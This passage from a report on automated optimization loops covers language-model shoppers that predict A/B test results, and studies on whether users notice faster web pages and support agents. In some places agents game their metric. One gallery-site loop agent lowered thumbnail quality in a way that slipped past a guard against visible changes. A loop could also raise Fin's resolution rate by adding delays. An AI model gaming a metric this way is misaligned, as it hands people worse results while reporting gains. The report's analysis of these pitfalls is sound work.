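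| Jiang and colleagues, Kuaishou | Strategies and their settings | 5 | 4 with higher sales | 4.8% higher sales value for the last |
| Wang and colleagues, YouTube | Optimizer, architecture, training target | Total not reported | 8 of the 9 reported | Up to 0.08% across YouTube |
| Wu and colleagues, Google Discover | Ranking weights and thresholds | Total not reported | 3 reported | 0.19% to 0.90% more engagement |
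| Li and colleagues, Meta | Model code and configuration | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### When a language model plays the customer

Because live tests are slow, some teams score changes with simulated users. Shopify's SimGym sends language-model shoppers through the old and new designs of an online store. It first groups the store's past visitors by behavior and uses them to build profiles with traits such as price sensitivity and how widely they browse. Each shopper gets a profile and something to look for. It sees the page, remembers its earlier steps and decides whether to put a product in the cart. A run with 600 shoppers takes about five minutes.

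*SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real buyers in A/B tests of redesigns at 50 shops. Using Gemini 3 Flash, the simulation correctly predicted whether the share of visitors adding a product to their cart would rise or fall at 77% of the shops (95% interval, 66% to 87%). The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.55. Without the behavioral profiles, the simulation was right at 44% of the shops. Without memory, it was right at 42%, and the errors often occurred because the shoppers kept repeating the same steps.

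Whether 77% is good depends on how well a simple guess would do. If 70% of past changes helped, always predicting success would be right 70% of the time. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) tested simulated users on 67 past marketing experiments and found about 70% agreement on direction, which was not clearly better than simple baselines. SimGym's correlation is stronger evidence than its 77%, because a constant guess can't produce a correlation. But a correlation of 0.55 means the predictions account for only about 30% of the variation between shops. The 50 shops had also made substantial visual changes, and the simulation may do worse on the small edits that make up most of a loop's work.

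Repeated runs of the same simulation can also give different results. Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of SimGym on 20 shops. Even with 700 simulated shoppers, two runs with identical settings showed the same direction of change in only about 73% of the shops. A loop that keeps a design after one such run will often keep one whose apparent gain is noise.

Simulated users are even less reliable at predicting the size of an effect. *UserArena* (October 2026) had eight simulators predict the result of one real A/B test of a ranking change. All eight got the direction right, but their predicted effects ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the real one. The most accurate simulator predicted 0.71 times the real effect, and two GPT-6 models predicted 1.58 and 2.15 times. Because this was only one test, the simulators may rank differently on others.

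Simulated customers make conversations too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing airline and retail customers in the same 165 tasks with the same GPT-5.2 agent serving them. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People often wrote short, incomplete messages and complained when things went wrong, while the simulators were polite and supplied details early. Short messages made up 1% of the GPT-4o simulator's messages and 29% of people's. A loop that tunes a support agent on simulators like these could make it worse at serving impatient or vague customers. In a small trial, prompting a simulator to behave more like the people in the study made it less realistic overall.

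The choice of simulator can also affect an agent's score as much as the change being tested. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The models simulated speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately, so a loop could make the service worse for these customers without lowering the agent's score.

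A loop will also optimize for whatever the simulator assumes about people. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes agents that edited a sales page while a formula simulated its visitors. The formula's only inputs were the presence and size of a call to action, the number of steps in a purchase and the length of the text. Customer testimonials had no positive weight, so adding them could never improve the simulated result, however real visitors might respond. The paper acknowledges that its estimate of how often plausible edits fail depends on these weights.

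Screening ideas with simulated users can still reduce the live traffic needed for testing. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would help real users, and a simulator classifies both good and bad ideas correctly 77% of the time. About eight of the good ideas and 21 of the 90 bad ones pass the screen. The team then runs about 28 live tests instead of 100, and 27% of them succeed instead of 10%, but it misses about two good ideas.

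A language model may screen proposals just as well by reading them as by simulating customers. Jiang and colleagues had a language model score recommendation strategies and compared the scores with live results. When one strategy had improved the main metric and another had worsened it, the model scored the better one higher in 87% of pairs.

A team should test either kind of screen on the team's own past A/B tests before letting a loop use it. Those tests should include failures, and the screen must predict their results better than simply assuming that every change helps. *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026) similarly treats AI judges' scores for visual design only as evidence until the judges' rankings agree with repeated human rankings. The team can also use past tests to correct exaggerated predictions. If a simulator has typically predicted twice the real effect,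 the team can halve its next prediction before deciding whether a live test could detect the gain.

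## Finding out whether users notice faster software

Faster software may still need testing on people, although it seems to need less than a new ranking formula does, because hardly anyone likes to wait. A benchmark measures time on a machine, and users may not experience the same saving. For example, a loop that ran on a website in 2026 produced a clear benchmark gain but no information about the site's visitors.

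### Two hundred experiments on a small website

A developer adapted Karpathy's loop to a small website with a photo gallery. The agent could edit eight files of templates, settings and styling. After most edits, the evaluator rebuilt the site and ran Lighthouse, Google's tool for testing web pages, which simulated a phone with a slow processor on a 4G connection. The metric was Largest Contentful Paint (LCP), the time until the largest image or block of text appears on the screen. The evaluator measured it on three pages and used the slowest time.

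Over 200 experiments, LCP fell 20%, from 2,638 ms to 2,109 ms. The largest gain, 222 ms, came from telling the browser not to draw gallery pictures that were off the screen. Removing an instruction to load a font early saved another 146 ms, because the font had competed with the main image for bandwidth on the slow connection.

The loop kept 147 changes, but only about 15 gave a measurable gain. About 70 were never tested with Lighthouse, and many others did not change LCP but improved something else, such as the size of the site.

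LCP on the unchanged site could vary by up to 370 ms between runs, which is more than any single change saved. The total saving of 529 ms is larger, so the slowest page probably got faster under the test conditions, but the exact amount is uncertain. The developer could have measured it more precisely by alternating between the original and final versions for 20 runs each, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes a run. If single runs have a standard deviation of 150 ms, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 47 ms.

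The developer had ruled out any visible change, and a guard rejected six edits that altered the structure of a page. But one kept change saved 76 ms partly by lowering the thumbnail quality setting from 80 to 60. The guard could not detect this because the page structure stayed the same, and some visitors might notice the coarser pictures more readily than the extra speed.

The run therefore probably made one page appear a few hundred milliseconds sooner on a simulated phone. The developer collected no data from real visitors, so nobody knows whether the page appeared sooner for them, or whether they noticed or behaved differently.

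### A small share of the wait

LCP at least covers most of what a visitor waits for. Many speed loops time a single component, and Amdahl's law gives the effect of that component on the whole. If a part takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast.

Suppose a template engine needs 53% less time, as Liquid did on its benchmark, and it accounts for a fifth of a 200 ms server response on a page that takes two seconds to load.

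| | Before | After | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template engine | 40 ms | 18.8 ms | 53% |
| Server response | 200 ms | 178.8 ms | 10.6% |
| Page load | 2,000 ms | 1,978.8 ms | 1.1% |

Here *f* is 0.02 and *s* is 2.13, so the page loads 1.011 times as fast. Even an engine that took no time would save the visitor only 40 ms. The company may still want the change to save on servers, since each one can handle more requests.

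The law assumes that the parts run one after another, but a browser does several things at once. Speeding up one step saves no time if the browser is waiting for another. A step can also slow down another without being part of it, as the font did. *Speedshop Tune*, Berkopec's consulting audit of Fin, the customer-support agent made by the software company Intercom, advised Intercom to diagram the steps that hold up an answer, replace scattered small benchmarks with a single agreed one, and track the full wait every day. A team running a loop can similarly time the whole page before and after the run, even if the loop's metric covers only one component.

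### Other people's phones and connections

A Lighthouse run is a lab measurement on one device and one network. A field measurement covers many real visits, so it gives a distribution of times. The usual summary for web pages is the 75th percentile, which means three quarters of visits were at least that fast.

web.dev's *Why lab and field data can be different*, a guide from Google, gives an example in which LCP was 3.0 seconds in the lab and 1.8 seconds at the 75th percentile in the field. In 88% of real visits it was 2.5 seconds or less, so at most 12% of visits were as slow as the lab test. An optimization that helps only at lab speeds would have done nothing for the rest.

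The guide lists several causes of such gaps. A lab test usually starts with an empty cache, while returning visitors already have some of the files. Browsers also restore a page almost instantly when someone presses the back button. The largest element can differ, because a small simulated screen might show a block of text where a bigger phone shows a slow-loading photo. In the field, the browser also stops looking for larger elements once the visitor scrolls, which tends to shorten the recorded time.

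Lab scores can also overstate how well a page performs for real users. *My Challenge to the Web Performance Community*, an essay from about 2021 by a Google engineer, cites an analysis in which almost half of the pages with a perfect Lighthouse score missed Google's recommended thresholds in the field, while many pages with poor scores met them all. Google has since replaced one of those thresholds, so the share may have changed, but the causes of the mismatch remain.

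The gallery site's tests simulated a connection of 1.6 megabits per second. Loading a font early slows the page on a connection like that but barely affects it on a fast one, so visitors with good connections may have gained nothing when the site stopped doing it. They may even see the proper font slightly later than before.

Simulating a slow device can still be the right choice if the complaints come from people with slow devices. Keir Lewis, an engineer at the recruiting-software company Metaview, describes using a loop to improve a page that shows an AI system's messages as they arrive. The page stuttered on customers' older laptops but not on the developers' fast ones. Claude Opus 4.5 built a benchmark that replayed a recorded session on a slowed processor, then tried one idea after another. The 95th percentile of frame time (the time the browser needs to draw one picture of the page)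 fell by about 76%.

That is a large gain on the frames most likely to cause visible stutter. But Lewis reports no measurements from customers' laptops, and the most valuable change removed animations the team had added to help people follow the stream of messages. Customers may well prefer the smoother page, but they would be judging the loss of the animations as well as the smoothness.

### Differences too small to notice

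Even a gain that field measurements confirm can be tiny. Cloudflare, which delivers websites through its own network, reports in *Agents Week* (2026) that it has the fastest connections in 60% of the world's 1,000 largest networks. The times come from real browsers, but Cloudflare's average lead over the next-fastest provider was only 6 ms.

*A Controlled User Study on Human Perception of Web Search Latency* (Arapakis, Bai and Cambazoglu, 2014) measured how much delay people can detect. Twelve people searched on Google or Yahoo while a script added between 0 and 1,750 ms to each response. After every search, they called the response "slow" or "normal". With less than 500 ms added, they did no better than chance, and with more than 1,000 ms they very likely noticed the delay. Between those two points, whether they noticed depended on the speed they were used to. An extra 750 ms was noticeable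 about 82% of the time on Google, the faster site, but no more often than chance on Yahoo.

These participants were watching for delays on every search, which most users don't do. In spring 2007, for *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*, Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone gave 40 people two mock search engines, one blue and one yellow, without telling them that the speeds differed. For the first ten searches, both engines were equally slow, taking two, three, four or five seconds depending on the participant. After that, one engine answered in 250 ms and the other stayed slow. Each person made 140 searches in about an hour and could choose between the engines for the first ten and the last ten.

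| Slow engine's wait | People | Estimated chance of choosing the fast engine | Average speed rating (50 = no difference, 100 = fast engine much faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 16 | 60% | 57 |
| 3 s | 8 | 57% | 46 |
| 4 s | 8 | 66% | 63 |
| 5 s | 8 | 81% | 71 |

People reliably rated the fast engine as faster only at five seconds. Their choices shifted at four seconds, though that result depends on three of the eight participants. The researchers found a weaker shift when they pooled the two- and three-second groups. The results for stated preference and satisfaction were inconclusive at every speed.

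Surprisingly, people could miss a gap of several seconds, which Brutlag and colleagues attribute partly to their study's design. The groups were small, and participants had 15 seconds to pick a result, counted from when the page appeared, so a slow engine didn't reduce their time to choose. People in a hurry would probably be less forgiving. But the study is closer to ordinary use than one that asks about speed after every search, and its participants still had a better chance of noticing a difference than most real users, who never get to compare the old and new versions side by side.

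Whether users notice a delay also depends on how long they expect to wait. In preliminary results from *Impact of Response Latency on User Behaviour in Mobile Web Search* (2021), people searching on phones tolerated about four times as much delay as earlier studies had reported for desktop computers. People may expect to wait even longer for AI assistants. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began every answer after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. Afterwards, 24% to 29% of the two-second group said they had noticed a delay, compared with 61% to 73% of the nine-second group and 80% to 83% of the 20-second group.

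By these standards, nobody would notice the 21 ms from the template engine. The gallery site's 529 ms is close to the smallest difference that attentive people could detect on a desktop search engine, so a typical visitor on a phone probably wouldn't notice it.

### Small delays that still change behavior

Google has also tested much smaller delays on live users, who responded to them. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports experiments that slowed the search page for randomly chosen groups of users and counted their daily searches.

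| Added delay | Where the server paused | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Before sending anything | 4 weeks | No measurable change |
| 100 ms | Before sending anything | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 ms | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 200 ms | After the ads | 4 weeks | −0.30% |
| 400 ms | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.59% |

The effect also grew with exposure. Users with the 400 ms delay searched 0.44% less in the first three weeks and 0.74% less in the next three. After Google removed the delay, they still searched 0.21% less than the control group over the following five weeks.

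Google did not ask these people whether they noticed the delay. The inference that they didn't rests on Arapakis and colleagues' finding that people rarely detect delays under 500 ms, and some users of a search engine as fast as Google may have been more sensitive. Still, the effect grew steadily as the delay rose from 100 to 400 ms, which is hard to explain unless speed affected how much people searched. "Nobody will notice" is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a gain in speed.

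The effect on any one person is very small. Someone who makes ten searches a day would make about one fewer every 17 days with the 400 ms delay. Brutlag (2009) argues in *Speed Matters*, Google's public summary, that a 0.5% loss has real consequences at the scale of Google and of most websites. Revenue can also fall more than usage. A two-second slowdown at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, cut queries per user by 1.8% and revenue per user by 4.3%, according to *The Cost of Latency*, a blog post that relays conference results from 2009.

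One explanation is that a short delay irritates people without their noticing. In *Unconscious Physiological Effects of Search Latency on Users and Their Click Behaviour* (2015), Barreda-Ángeles, Arapakis and colleagues added delays of 500, 750 or 1,000 ms to searches by 19 people. The participants' questionnaire answers did not change significantly, but electrodes recorded stronger responses in the skin and in the muscle that draws the eyebrows into a frown. The evidence is suggestive at best. The frown response was strongest at 750 ms and weaker at 1,000 ms, which is odd if longer waits annoy people more.

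The same paper compares cases in Yahoo's logs where one user made the same search twice and got identical results at different speeds. When the gap was at least 500 ms, people were more likely to click only on the faster page than only on the slower one. Comparing each user with themselves removes a lot of bias, but Google's randomized tests are stronger evidence because nobody assigned the speeds in Yahoo's logs at random. A page might have loaded slowly because the user's computer was busy with something else, which could also have distracted the user from clicking.

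### A support agent that scored better when slower

In all the search experiments, delay did harm or made no difference. Intercom got the opposite result with Fin in late 2024. Tabacof (2025) explains in *Slower Feels Smarter* that the company couldn't easily make Fin faster for a test, so it slowed some conversations down.

| Added delay | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 5 s | 4% |
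| 10 s | 3% |
| 15 s | 2% |
| 20 s | 1% |

Customers didn't know about the test, and Intercom received no complaints it could trace to it. The delays were long enough to perceive, but Intercom hid them within Fin's normal variation by giving the longest delays to the fewest conversations. At the time, the slowest 1% of ordinary answers already took at least 20 seconds longer than the median.

Fin's resolution rate, the share of conversations it handles without passing them to a person, rose by up to 2 percentage points with the longer delays. Most of the increase came from people who received an answer and left without giving feedback or asking for a human. Some of them had surely given up. But the share who clicked to say the answer had helped also rose, by about 0.4 points, and negative feedback did not increase. Satisfaction surveys showed no clear change. Intercom found similar results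 in two more experiments, including one on an older bot that answers much faster because it doesn't use a language model.

Tabacof suggests that people take a longer wait as a sign of effort, and the trial by Tan and colleagues gives this some support. On a seven-point scale, people rated answers that began after two seconds at 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20. The longer waits raised ratings by only about a third of a point, but the delay did not affect how GPT-4o wrote the answers. Of those who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing. People in all three groups sent similar numbers of prompts, so waiting changed their opinions more than their behavior.

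An autoresearch loop that used Fin's resolution rate as its metric could raise the rate by adding a pause, and its keep rule would accept the change. Intercom decided that faster answers were better for its customers, regardless of their effect on the resolution rate. By March 2025 it had cut Fin's median wait for the first words of an answer to seven seconds, 60% below its peak.

Intercom also changed how it tests other improvements. If a new version of Fin gives better answers and is also faster, the extra speed can lower the resolution rate and hide the gain from the better answers. Intercom therefore adds a third group, which gets the new version with a delay to match the old speed. Suppose the old version resolves 60% of conversations, the new one also resolves 60%, and the new one with the delay resolves 61.5%. The better answers raise the resolution rate by 1.5 points, and the extra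 speed lowers it by the same amount. An ordinary two-group test would have shown no improvement.

### Testing a speed gain on real users

The team first needs to establish whether the gain reaches users' devices. It can randomly serve the old or new version over the same weeks and record the full wait, from the click to the main content. For an AI agent, the equivalent wait runs from pressing "send" to the first words of the answer, which is how Intercom's *A deep dive into Fin's answering speed* defines Fin's speed.

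The results should give the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile, along with the dates. Suppose a change saves 600 ms on old phones, which account for the slowest 10% of visits, and nothing elsewhere. The 95th percentile falls by 600 ms, but the median and the 75th stay the same. A team that tracked only the 75th would conclude that the loop had failed. Reporting only the 95th would exaggerate what most people gained.

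Field data can also make a faster page look slower, because it includes only people who stay until the page loads. If visitors on very slow connections start waiting for the page because it is faster, their long load times enter the data for the first time and raise the upper percentiles. Counting the visits in each group that began but never finished loading shows whether this has happened.

The team can test whether people notice the difference by running a blind comparison on participants' own devices. Each person does the same kind of task with both versions, in random order and without knowing what differs, and then says which was faster. Guessing alone would give about 50% correct answers. With 40 people, at least 27 must be right for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If half of the participants can tell and the rest guess, about 75% will answer correctly, and the test will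 detect this roughly nine times in ten. If only one in five can tell, the team would need about 200 people for a good chance of detecting it. Some pairs should be identical, to show whether people favor the second version they see. Brutlag and colleagues did something similar by running both engines at the same slow speed in the first round, which revealed who preferred blue or yellow.

Users who can't tell two versions apart in a blind comparison may still behave differently, as Google's delays show, so the last step is a randomized trial. It should assign people rather than page views or conversations, and last several weeks. Intercom randomized by conversation to spare its users repeated delays, but such a test can't show whether people who keep getting slow answers eventually stop coming back. That gradual effect made up a good part of the loss in Google's trial. The main metric should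 be one that doesn't improve when people give up, such as completed purchases or return visits.

The gallery site's loop would also need a third group of users, who would get the coarser thumbnails at the old speed. Otherwise, if the coarser thumbnails reduced visits to the gallery, the team might wrongly blame the speed or overlook a benefit from it.

Such a trial needs many users. If the number of searches per user has a standard deviation equal to its average, the usual sample-size formula gives about 460,000 users per version to detect Google's 0.59% change and four million to detect a 0.20% change. If the effect shrank in proportion to the delay, the template engine's 21 ms would change searches by about 0.03%, and detecting that would take about 180 million users per version.

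Before running the loop, a team can get a rough answer by adding a delay to the current version, as Google and Intercom did. If slowing the page by 300 ms for a small share of users makes no measurable difference over several weeks, saving 300 ms probably won't either, and the loop might do more good on another metric. The test is imperfect because people may react more strongly to losing speed than to gaining it. If they do, the test is more likely to overestimate the value of a speedup than to miss it.

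Developers of smaller sites will usually be limited to field measurements and perhaps a blind comparison. They can then decide which changes to keep based on how much maintenance each one needs. On the gallery site, three of the cleanest improvements were deletions, including the font instruction, and those are worth keeping even if no visitor notices. The agent also added rendering rules to more than 40 page elements, and none of the rules had a measurable effect alone. If removing them all leaves the field measurements unchanged, the developer can leave them out and have fewer rules to maintain.
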